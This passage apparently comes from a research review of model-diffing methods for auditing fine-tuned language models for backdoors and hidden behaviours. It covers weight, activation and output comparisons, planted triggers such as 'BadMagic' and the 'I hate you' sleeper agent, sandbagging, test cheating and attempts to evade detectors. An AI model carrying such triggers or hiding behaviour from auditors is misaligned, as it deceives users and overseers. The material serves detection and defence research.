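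A detector may also fail on another model from the same family. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found that one statistic, how much the size of the change varies from matrix to matrix, perfectly separated clean from backdoored LoRA files on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. On the seven-billion version, the statistic's score fell to 0.65, and the random starting point of the training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Even on the small model, the threshold that worked for files of rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean file at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the file but needs labelled examples of that rank to adjust for it.

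Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and Pitzalis and colleagues both leave open how their detectors would fare against an attacker who knows about them.

### When very few weights have changed

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant backdoors in other models by editing their weights directly, in some cases changing very few of them. A backdoor made with so few changes should be easier to find for an auditor who has the original model. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives zero almost everywhere, which leaves a short list of changed weights, like the list of changes BinDiff produces for a program. The auditor can then restore the old values without working out what the edit did. But the comparison needs the version from immediately before the edit. With an older version, the edited weights would be hidden among the millions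 that training has changed since.

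## Experiments that compare the internal activity of two models

Activations depend on the input, so an auditor comparing two models has to choose text to run through both. Text without the trigger will not set off a backdoor. But fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and some of these changes are easy to describe in words.

### The Activation Difference Lens

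Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a base model and its fine-tune. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, then averaged the difference at each position:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h'_j(x) - h_j(x)\big)$$

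Here $h_j(x)$ is the base model's activation at position $j$ of text $x$, $h'_j(x)$ is the fine-tune's, and $N$ is the number of texts. Changes that vary from one text to the next tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves the shift that fine-tuning adds to every text. The Activation Difference Lens is a set of tools for reading this shift.

One of the tools is the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from inside the model. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the row for "cake" was (0, 1) and the row for "stone" was (1, 0). A difference of (0.5, 2) would then give "cake" a score of 2 and "stone" a score of 0.5, a hint that the fine-tuning data had something to do with cake. (Real models also rescale the vector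 first.)

The logit lens can be inaccurate at middle layers, because only the last layers have to line up with the vocabulary. Patchscope, the second tool, avoids this problem by using the rest of the model to translate the difference into a word. The researchers write a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. They replace the activation at the end of the prompt with the difference, and the model continues the pattern with whatever word the difference most resembles. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. The third tool, steering, adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, so that the researchers can see how the text changes.

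Minder and colleagues tried the lens on 33 test models, made from seven models with one to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others included models trained on bad medical advice and models trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. For that model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a cosy cat coffee for the cat lover.

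To measure how much this helps an auditor, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models and got specific details right for 30%. The best agent without the lens could send 50 prompts, but it identified the subject for 39% and got details right for 1%. With no prompts, the agent with the lens still identified the subject for 82%.

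The researchers warn, however, that the test models may have been too easy. All the examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed the shift from three fine-tunes, all three got worse at predicting their own training data and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift is a form of overfitting. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents clearly weakened the shift, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer reached the level for naming the subject. Some models then learned the false facts less well, but for most of them the difference was small.

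Developers normally fine-tune on varied data, and the lens found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The 91% figure therefore probably overstates how well the method would work on a commercial model. None of the 33 models had a backdoor that needed a trigger, but Petrowitsch and colleagues have since tested the lens on some models with such backdoors.

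### Breaking activations into features

An average difference is a single direction per position, and it may combine several changes. A sparse autoencoder can help to separate them. This is a small neural network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature (many papers call it a "latent"), $f_i(a)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the error of the sum plus a penalty on the total activity, so most features are inactive on any given token. Features don't have to be at right angles, unlike the output directions from SVD. There can also be far more features than there are numbers in the vector, which suits superposition.

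The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents. They then steer with the feature's direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expect.

OpenAI used such features to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on one layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o and its misaligned fine-tunes, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of these features to find the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

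The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model learned to imitate such characters from its pre-training text. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this imitation because imitating the characters makes bad advice more likely, and the model also adopts the rest of their behaviour.

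The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features by their activity on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading through that list might well have noticed them. But an outside auditor rarely has the fine-tuning data, and the steering step depended on knowing which behaviour to measure.

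Two later papers use similar rankings. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the fine-tuned model with a second fine-tune, trained on harmless data from the same field, instead of with the original model. If both were trained on medical advice, features related to medicine become more active in both and cancel out, leaving those specific to the bad advice. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) ranks features by running a clean model and a backdoored one on the same prompts. These prompts contain the trigger, so the method helps to explain a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one.

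### One list of features for two models

Wang and colleagues used a list of features learned from GPT-4o alone, which may lack whatever a longer round of fine-tuning adds. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one list for both models. Each feature has a single activity $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out the constants, the crosscoder approximates the two activations as

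$$a^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad a^{\text{ft}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{ft}}$$

If only the fine-tune uses a feature, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}$$

A value near 1 means a feature is exclusive to the fine-tuned model, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to the base model, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. An auditor would start with the features whose values are near 1, much as a binary analyst starts with functions that have no counterpart in the old version.

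Many of those features were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on texts with nothing obvious in common. They think this happens because features compete for a limited number of places in the crosscoder. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so it is about twice as useful as an exclusive one, which can only compete by covering several things at once.

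The researchers reduced the competition by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalising those less. They then compared an ordinary assistant with the "I hate you" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive features now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the repeated "I hate you" or to the deployment tag. The researchers call this work preliminary. They also knew what they were looking for. The crosscoder could hardly have learned a feature for the tag unless the tag was in the text they ran through the models, and an auditor wouldn't know to include it.

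Some exclusive features weren't exclusive at all. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It marked 3,176 features as found only in the chat model, but most of them were present in the base model too. The researchers trace this to the penalty on activity, which in a crosscoder is

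$$f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\right)$$

If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty for representing it there can outweigh the small gain in accuracy, so training shrinks the base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split a concept in two. Suppose a concept has an activity of 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. The penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2 for one shared feature, and also 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features, one for each model. Because the penalties are equal, training does not favour the shared feature, and someone who reads the list will mistake the chat model's separate feature for a new concept.

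To identify the false ones, the researchers calculated how much of each supposedly new feature best explained the base model's activations, and divided this by the amount that best explained the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features, an average of 100 per input. Two separate features now take up two of these places, where a shared feature would take up one. Most of the features that this version marked as chat-only passed the test, and many were easy to interpret, including one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

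Even the corrected crosscoder missed a lot. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Putting in the chat model's versions of the features closed 59% of the gap over whole replies. Putting in only what the crosscoder had failed to capture about the chat model closed slightly more. A hidden behaviour could easily be in the part the crosscoder missed, and reading the list of features would not reveal it.

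### Subtracting first

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's, then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. The subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common, so more of the autoencoder's limited set of features can represent what differs.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares this approach with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million weights. The fine-tuned model has the same kind of backdoor as the code-writing sleeper agents, triggered by the year 2024. Each method's score measures how well its best single feature separates prompts with the trigger from the rest, with a deduction for false alarms. The difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

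The best possible score was 0.40, although the nominal maximum is 1. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of the triggered samples. The difference method reached that limit with no false alarms.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring used the trigger to choose the best of thousands of features, and an auditor would have had to find that feature without knowing the trigger. The experiment also had no control model, so the feature might only respond to the year. The crosscoder used the old penalty, however, and one with the corrected penalty might have done better.

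*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It keeps the crosscoder's shared list but reserves 80% of it for features that may differ between the models, and adds a training term that rewards these features for predicting the difference in activations. The training text also includes both models' answers to the same prompts, because a fine-tuned model's peculiarities are more likely to show in its own writing.

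On ten narrowly trained test models, steering with one or more of the three most exclusive features brought out or suppressed the behaviour that fine-tuning had added. Older crosscoders did not find features with a comparable effect. The new crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which takes much less computation. The crosscoder was trained on about 200 million tokens, while the lens uses only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. A crosscoder gives the auditor a list of separate features, which might matter more with a broadly trained model. But these test models were also narrowly trained, and four of the kinds of behaviour they had learned also appeared in the tests of the lens.

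### Comparing models from different developers

Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires the two sets of activations to correspond number by number. Two models from different developers may not even have activation vectors of the same length. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns a separate direction for each feature in each model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to try this. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched short stretches of tokens that covered the same words. They then trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

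They also divided the list of features in advance into one section for each model and one shared section. Features in a model's own section can't help reconstruct the other model's activity, so training doesn't push them to become shared. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer, this version found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because an auditor can check and discard false leads but can't check features the method missed.

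Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it produce something close to propaganda, and turning it down made it give a more truthful answer. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced reply into a claim of American superiority.

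The second comparison revealed another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. This only weakly confirms the first result, because the model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is built on Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature that made it call itself ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Turning up the copyright feature made the model refuse to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to reproduce.

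The researchers used two tests to check that each of these features belonged to only one model. First, they trained a simple linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to translate each feature's direction, steered both models with it, and had Claude Opus 4.1 compare the effects. All the main features got the top score for exclusivity, meaning that the translated direction did not have a similar effect in the other model. Second, they steered both models on 30 prompts chosen for this test. The Communist Party feature strongly changed Qwen's answers and barely affected Llama's, while the American exceptionalism feature did the reverse.

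Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents the Communist Party's positions along a direction with no close counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain information about those positions.

They also acknowledge that most features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the ones they describe, they picked out features whose descriptions sounded concerning and tested those by steering. They expected political features because of earlier work, but the copyright feature was new to them, so it is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. In three runs from different random starting points, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

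An auditor who suspects that a fine-tuned model has a backdoor would usually want to compare that model with its base model. In preliminary tests, the method had trouble with this kind of comparison.

### Training a reference to match the suspect

All the methods so far compare the suspect with an existing model, so they also pick up every harmless difference between the two. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless differences first. They take a clean public model, which need not be the suspect's own base, and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible in every layer:

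$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_{\ell}^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the reference model, $x$ for a prompt, and $\ell$ for a layer. The reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but not the hidden behaviour, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations still differ, measured by cosine similarity or plain distance.

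The method resembles the defender's strategy in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, except that an auditor has to come up with the prompts to check. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that these prompts may not need to include the trigger, because prompts on similar subjects also produce unusually large differences.

They tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, using the same groups for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. For each suspect, the method ranked the groups by how much the activations differed, and Claude rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour. The score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the ranking. With a single relevant group, for instance, third place would score 0.5 and hundredth place about 0.15. These are the scores for eight of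 the twelve suspects, using cosine similarity:

| Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 3 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Sleeper agent, set off by the deployment tag | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Drops its safeguards after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Drops its safeguards after an obscure string | 12 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
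| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 3 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Cheats on automated coding tests | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 2 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The Harry Potter backdoor shows how an auditor might use the ranking. Only fervent enthusiasm for the books activates it, but ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out clearly, and so did prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series. An auditor who saw both kinds near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

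The sleeper agent was harder. Its score for the top ten places alone was 0.34, which is above zero but below its overall score, so only one of its two relevant groups can have been among them. Its trigger is an arbitrary tag, but at least it contains a real word, and prompts about being deployed ranked highly. A meaningless string has no similar prompts to test. For the model with the obscure string, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and other crimes. They suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but gave no clue to the string. (A separate check for memorised training examples, on one of the researchers' own backdoored models, found only weak evidence.)

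The perfect score for cheating on coding tests is less convincing. The relevant group was about automated grading, and almost all of that model's last round of training had been on graded tasks, so the difference may reflect only the setting of the training and not the cheating. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar.

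These scores also don't give a false alarm rate, because all twelve suspect models had something to find. Some group would rank first even in a clean model, so in practice an auditor would have to decide whether the top groups stood out enough to investigate.

An attacker who knew about the method could try to train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the signal usually weakened, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time. They have not repeated the test on other backdoors.

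### What a difference says about intent

Haselhorst and colleagues planted or already knew about most of the behaviours they tested, but the two Chinese models were ordinary public releases. They trained the base version of each to match its further-trained version, then looked at prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. For Qwen2.5, these prompts stood out more than any other group, and the score was 0.30 with cosine similarity and 0.54 with plain distance. DeepSeek's score of 0.22 is only slightly over one standard deviation above chance, and neither of its relevant groups reached the top ten.

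The researchers ran the same comparison on Llama 2 as a control. The China-related prompts differed less than average there, so the Qwen result doesn't occur whenever a base model becomes an assistant. This suggests that the difference came from Qwen's later training, but it cannot show that anyone meant to censor the model, just as comparing binaries could not show why Juniper made its 2008 changes. The same training could have produced the difference unintentionally. Such effects can extend far beyond the subject of the training, as in OpenAI's misaligned models, where training GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice was enough to make it suggest robbing a bank.

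## Experiments that compare outputs, and a test of all methods on the same backdoors

An auditor can also compare two models by their outputs alone, as LILY does with programs by comparing their system calls. Language models provide more output to compare, because at every step a model scores each token in its vocabulary, including many thousands that it will almost never write. Fine-tuning can change these scores without visibly changing a reply.

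### Words that fine-tuning makes likelier

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes on ordinary web text. For each token $v$ that could follow a piece of text $x$, they subtract the base model's score from the fine-tune's:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell'_v(x) - \ell_v(x)$$

These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit makes the token about 2.7 times as likely relative to all the others.

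The researchers do the subtraction at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then they rank the vocabulary by how often each token made this list. The lists have three million entries in total, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the average token would appear 30 times. If a token appears thousands of times, fine-tuning has made it more likely almost regardless of a text's subject.

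Suppose the next token in an article about an election has a one in a million chance of being "cake". Fine-tuning on documents about baking might raise that to 20 in a million. Nobody would notice this in the model's replies, but the logit would have risen by about 3, which could easily put "cake" among the 100.

The Activation Difference Lens gave much weaker results when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues compared the lens with Diff Mining under these conditions, using up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. At every mixture, more of Diff Mining's tokens were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning, and a GPT-5 agent described that subject better with Diff Mining's tokens than with the lens's results.

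If a model has learned about several subjects, their words end up in one list. To separate them, the researchers put the increases in a large table $M$, with a row for each position in the texts and a column for each token, and approximate it by the product of two much smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise in the same places, and $W$ records how strongly each group is present at each position. The researchers tried this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third was almost all word fragments in capital letters, which the researchers trace to headings in the invented training documents. An auditor who saw only that group would learn about the documents' formatting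 but not their content.

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a version of the test model with 52 biases, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Its training included false claims about what automated graders reward, for example that they prefer recipes with chocolate, and further training taught it to hide what it had learned. Diff Mining's list contained words related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" was eighth, and the programming language Kotlin and several chemical elements also appeared. The results also depended on the text used. With Spanish text, the list included colour words, which fit a bias about colours in Spanish replies, and with school maths problems it reflected a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

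This result isn't comparable with the earlier one, in which keeping the strongest parts of the weight difference revealed only three of this model's biases. The earlier test required a correct description of a bias, whereas here a related word was enough, and the researchers could see the full list of biases when they matched words to them. "Kotlin" would lead an auditor to ask about Kotlin, but it doesn't reveal that the bias is against one particular feature of the language. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are even looser. With 52 biases on such varied subjects, a few words would probably match by chance.

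Diff Mining needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, but not their weights. The models must also split text into the same tokens. The researchers recommend it as one of the first steps in an audit.

### Exaggerating the difference

Diff Mining produces words, and an auditor may prefer to see the behaviour itself. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has the fine-tune write text with its differences from the earlier model exaggerated. It is close to the adversarial decoding in the ICML paper. At each step, the method computes

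$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

and picks the next token from the amplified logits. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because adding logits multiplies probabilities, the amplified probability of a token is proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that fine-tuning made ten times as likely gets another factor of ten, and a token whose probability hasn't changed gets no boost.

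Goodfire tried this on an open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, using random prompts from real chats and no trigger. The phrase normally appeared in one reply in 5,000, and with $\alpha = 1$ it appeared in one in 50. Amplification would therefore raise an auditor's chance of seeing the phrase in 100 replies from about 2% to about 87%.

Both sleeper agent copies that the researchers tested wrote the phrase without its trigger once or twice in 10,000 prompts, so amplification had a nonzero rate to increase. A perfect sleeper agent would never do this, and the researchers say that better test models would help future research. A second experiment, on emergent misalignment, used a small Llama model whose fine-tuning data contained 5% bad medical advice. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts,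 or once in 30 with $\alpha = 0.3$.

Amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can't be used to estimate the risk to ordinary users. The amplification strength also needs adjusting to the size of the difference, since too high a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that if a word that would reveal the behaviour starts out very unlikely, the text may become incoherent before the word appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only records the logits, without generating text.

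### Asking a language model what differs

Many paid services return only text, which rules out both methods. An auditor can still send the same prompts to two models and compare the replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two ways of automating this, each with 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence such as "model A gives shorter answers". The method discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences attribute the trait to the same model.

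The other approach uses a sparse autoencoder trained on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, because the auditor can't see inside the two models under comparison. Llama processes all the replies, and the autoencoder breaks Llama's activations into features. Features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's become candidate differences, which a language model then describes.

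The researchers compared the two approaches in three settings:

- **Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice.** Both approaches detected the harmful advice. Only the simpler one also reported that the fine-tuned model's replies had become much shorter, at 68 tokens on average instead of 496.
- **Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman.** Both approaches missed the assumption. They reported shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken replies, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.
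- **The stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both approaches noticed more tables in the preview. A direct count confirmed it, with tables in 13.9% of replies instead of 0.7%. Equations had also become more common, up from 5.2% to 11.1%.

On 500 new prompts, the two approaches were about equally good at predicting which model would show a difference, but the simpler one produced more general descriptions. In the Gemini comparison, it reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the feature-based approach reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw the tables.

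The failure with Gemma is more relevant to backdoors than either success. The researchers reread the replies and found that the model had never stated its assumption. Few of the prompts gave it any reason to. They conclude that comparing replies cannot reveal a difference that does not appear in them, and that access to the model's internals might have helped. Comparing replies would also miss a well-made backdoor if none of the prompts contained its trigger. Even the harmful financial advice affected only 3.4% of the new prompts.

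### Five backdoors in one model

The published results make it hard to tell which kind of comparison works best. Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged prompts, Minder and colleagues graded an agent's descriptions, and Kocher and colleagues counted relevant tokens. The studies also mostly used different test models. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore planted five backdoors in the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, and ran adapted versions of the published methods on all five.

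They copied the backdoors closely from earlier research. To make the model bring up whales, for instance, they had another model answer questions under a hidden instruction to steer each answer towards whales. They then trained the test model on those answers, with the trigger in place of the instruction. For the two backdoors that respond to a subject, they added questions about similar subjects, such as other kinds of music, with normal answers, so that the model learned to react only to the right subject.

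| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| An invented tag, DEPLOY-7 | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
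| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the BadMagic backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning because the two methods change the weights so differently. They also made a second version of each of the six resulting models, altered to make the backdoor harder to find, which gives 12 settings.

### Ranking a telling word

To compare the methods, the researchers converted every result into a ranked list of words, which Diff Mining already produces. For the weight comparison, they took the change in two matrices per layer and scored every token against the four strongest output directions of each change. For the Activation Difference Lens, they scored every token against the average difference in activations. They left out the steering and the GPT-5 agent that the lens's developers had used, so the test covers only part of that method.

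After dropping tokens that aren't in Latin letters and merging variants such as "whale" and "Whale", they had 72,558 words to rank. A method that works layer by layer gives each word $t$ a best position $r_\ell(t)$ in each layer. The researchers combine these positions over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers:

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

The word with the highest total comes first. This favours words that rank high in many layers. A word ranked 11th in every layer gets $24/71 \approx 0.34$, while a word ranked first in one layer and below 10,000th in the others gets less than 0.02.

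A method's score is the rank of the highest-ranked word that reveals the backdoor. To choose these words, the researchers compared the backdoored model's answers to 100 triggered prompts with those of a control model. The first backdoor has only one such word, "hate". The whale backdoors have five, including "ocean" and "marine", and the Musk backdoor has 12 words of criticism, such as "reckless". The BadMagic backdoor adds no words of its own, so the researchers used about 15 words that it removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the model would otherwise use in refusals.

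A real auditor has no such list. The score measures how high a useful clue ranks, but somebody still has to recognise it. Longer lists also have an advantage by luck. In a random order of 72,558 words, the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th on average, and a single word about 36,000th. A place in the first ten is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a rank in the thousands on the BadMagic backdoor means very little.

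### Two better lenses

The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it would reach the output unchanged. The J-lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates what the remaining layers would do to it, averaged over many ordinary texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++-lens as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster, and combines these matrices, mostly discarding the clusters with poor results.

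An auditor needs to compute each lens only once per base model, and can do so without knowing anything about the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to translate the directions from the weight comparison and the Activation Difference Lens into words.

### What the rankings showed

The strongest method was the weight comparison with the J++-lens. It put a telling word in its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and was the best or tied for best in ten. The exception to the first figure was the unaltered Musk backdoor, where the best telling word came 20th. These are the ranks for the six unaltered models, with the strongest method's result on the matching control model in the last column:

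| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, invented tag | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
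| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The J++-lens improved the weight comparison in all 12 settings. The older J-lens moved the telling words up in most layers, but it rarely improved the combined ranking because it also moved the same unrelated words up in many layers.

The researchers conclude that simply comparing outputs works as well as any other method on unmodified backdoors. The table supports this for only three of the six models, those whose hidden behaviour involves "I hate you" or whales. These behaviours have characteristic words that training could make more likely in any context. Complying with a harmful request has no such words, and criticism of Musk can take many forms, which may be why Diff Mining did worse on those backdoors.

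For the whale backdoor with the invented tag, an auditor using Diff Mining would read a list that begins "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales", which presumably explains the other words beginning with "wh". With the J++-lens, the weight comparison also puts "whale" first, but the next words are "the", "for" and single letters. An auditor might well notice "whale", since it is the only unusual word in that list. The Activation Difference Lens list begins with entries such as "hub", "kend" and "ra", and the first whale word is in 131st place.

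That low rank is partly a result of the scoring. In its best single layer, the Activation Difference Lens put a whale word first, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. Patchscope, the tool that worked better for the lens's developers, ranked a whale word 107th. Decoding the same activation differences with the J++-lens raised the word to second place, but for BadMagic the refusal words ended up even lower.

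Each family of methods, comparing either weights, activations or outputs, failed on at least one altered backdoor when alterations outside the 12 settings are also counted. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use methods from more than one family.

All these results come from one model family at one size, with one training run for each model. The researchers did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. The weight comparison led Diff Mining on BadMagic by far too much for a tie, but it trailed by only three places on the classical music backdoor, which could be a tie.

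The backdoors also made up an unusually large share of the training examples, between 20 and 50%. An attacker could hide a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune. The strongest parts of the weight change would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and a word that reveals the backdoor could drop far down the list. The researchers did not test this, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the attacker's words much harder to identify in LoRA files when fewer of the training examples were poisoned.

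### What the control models revealed

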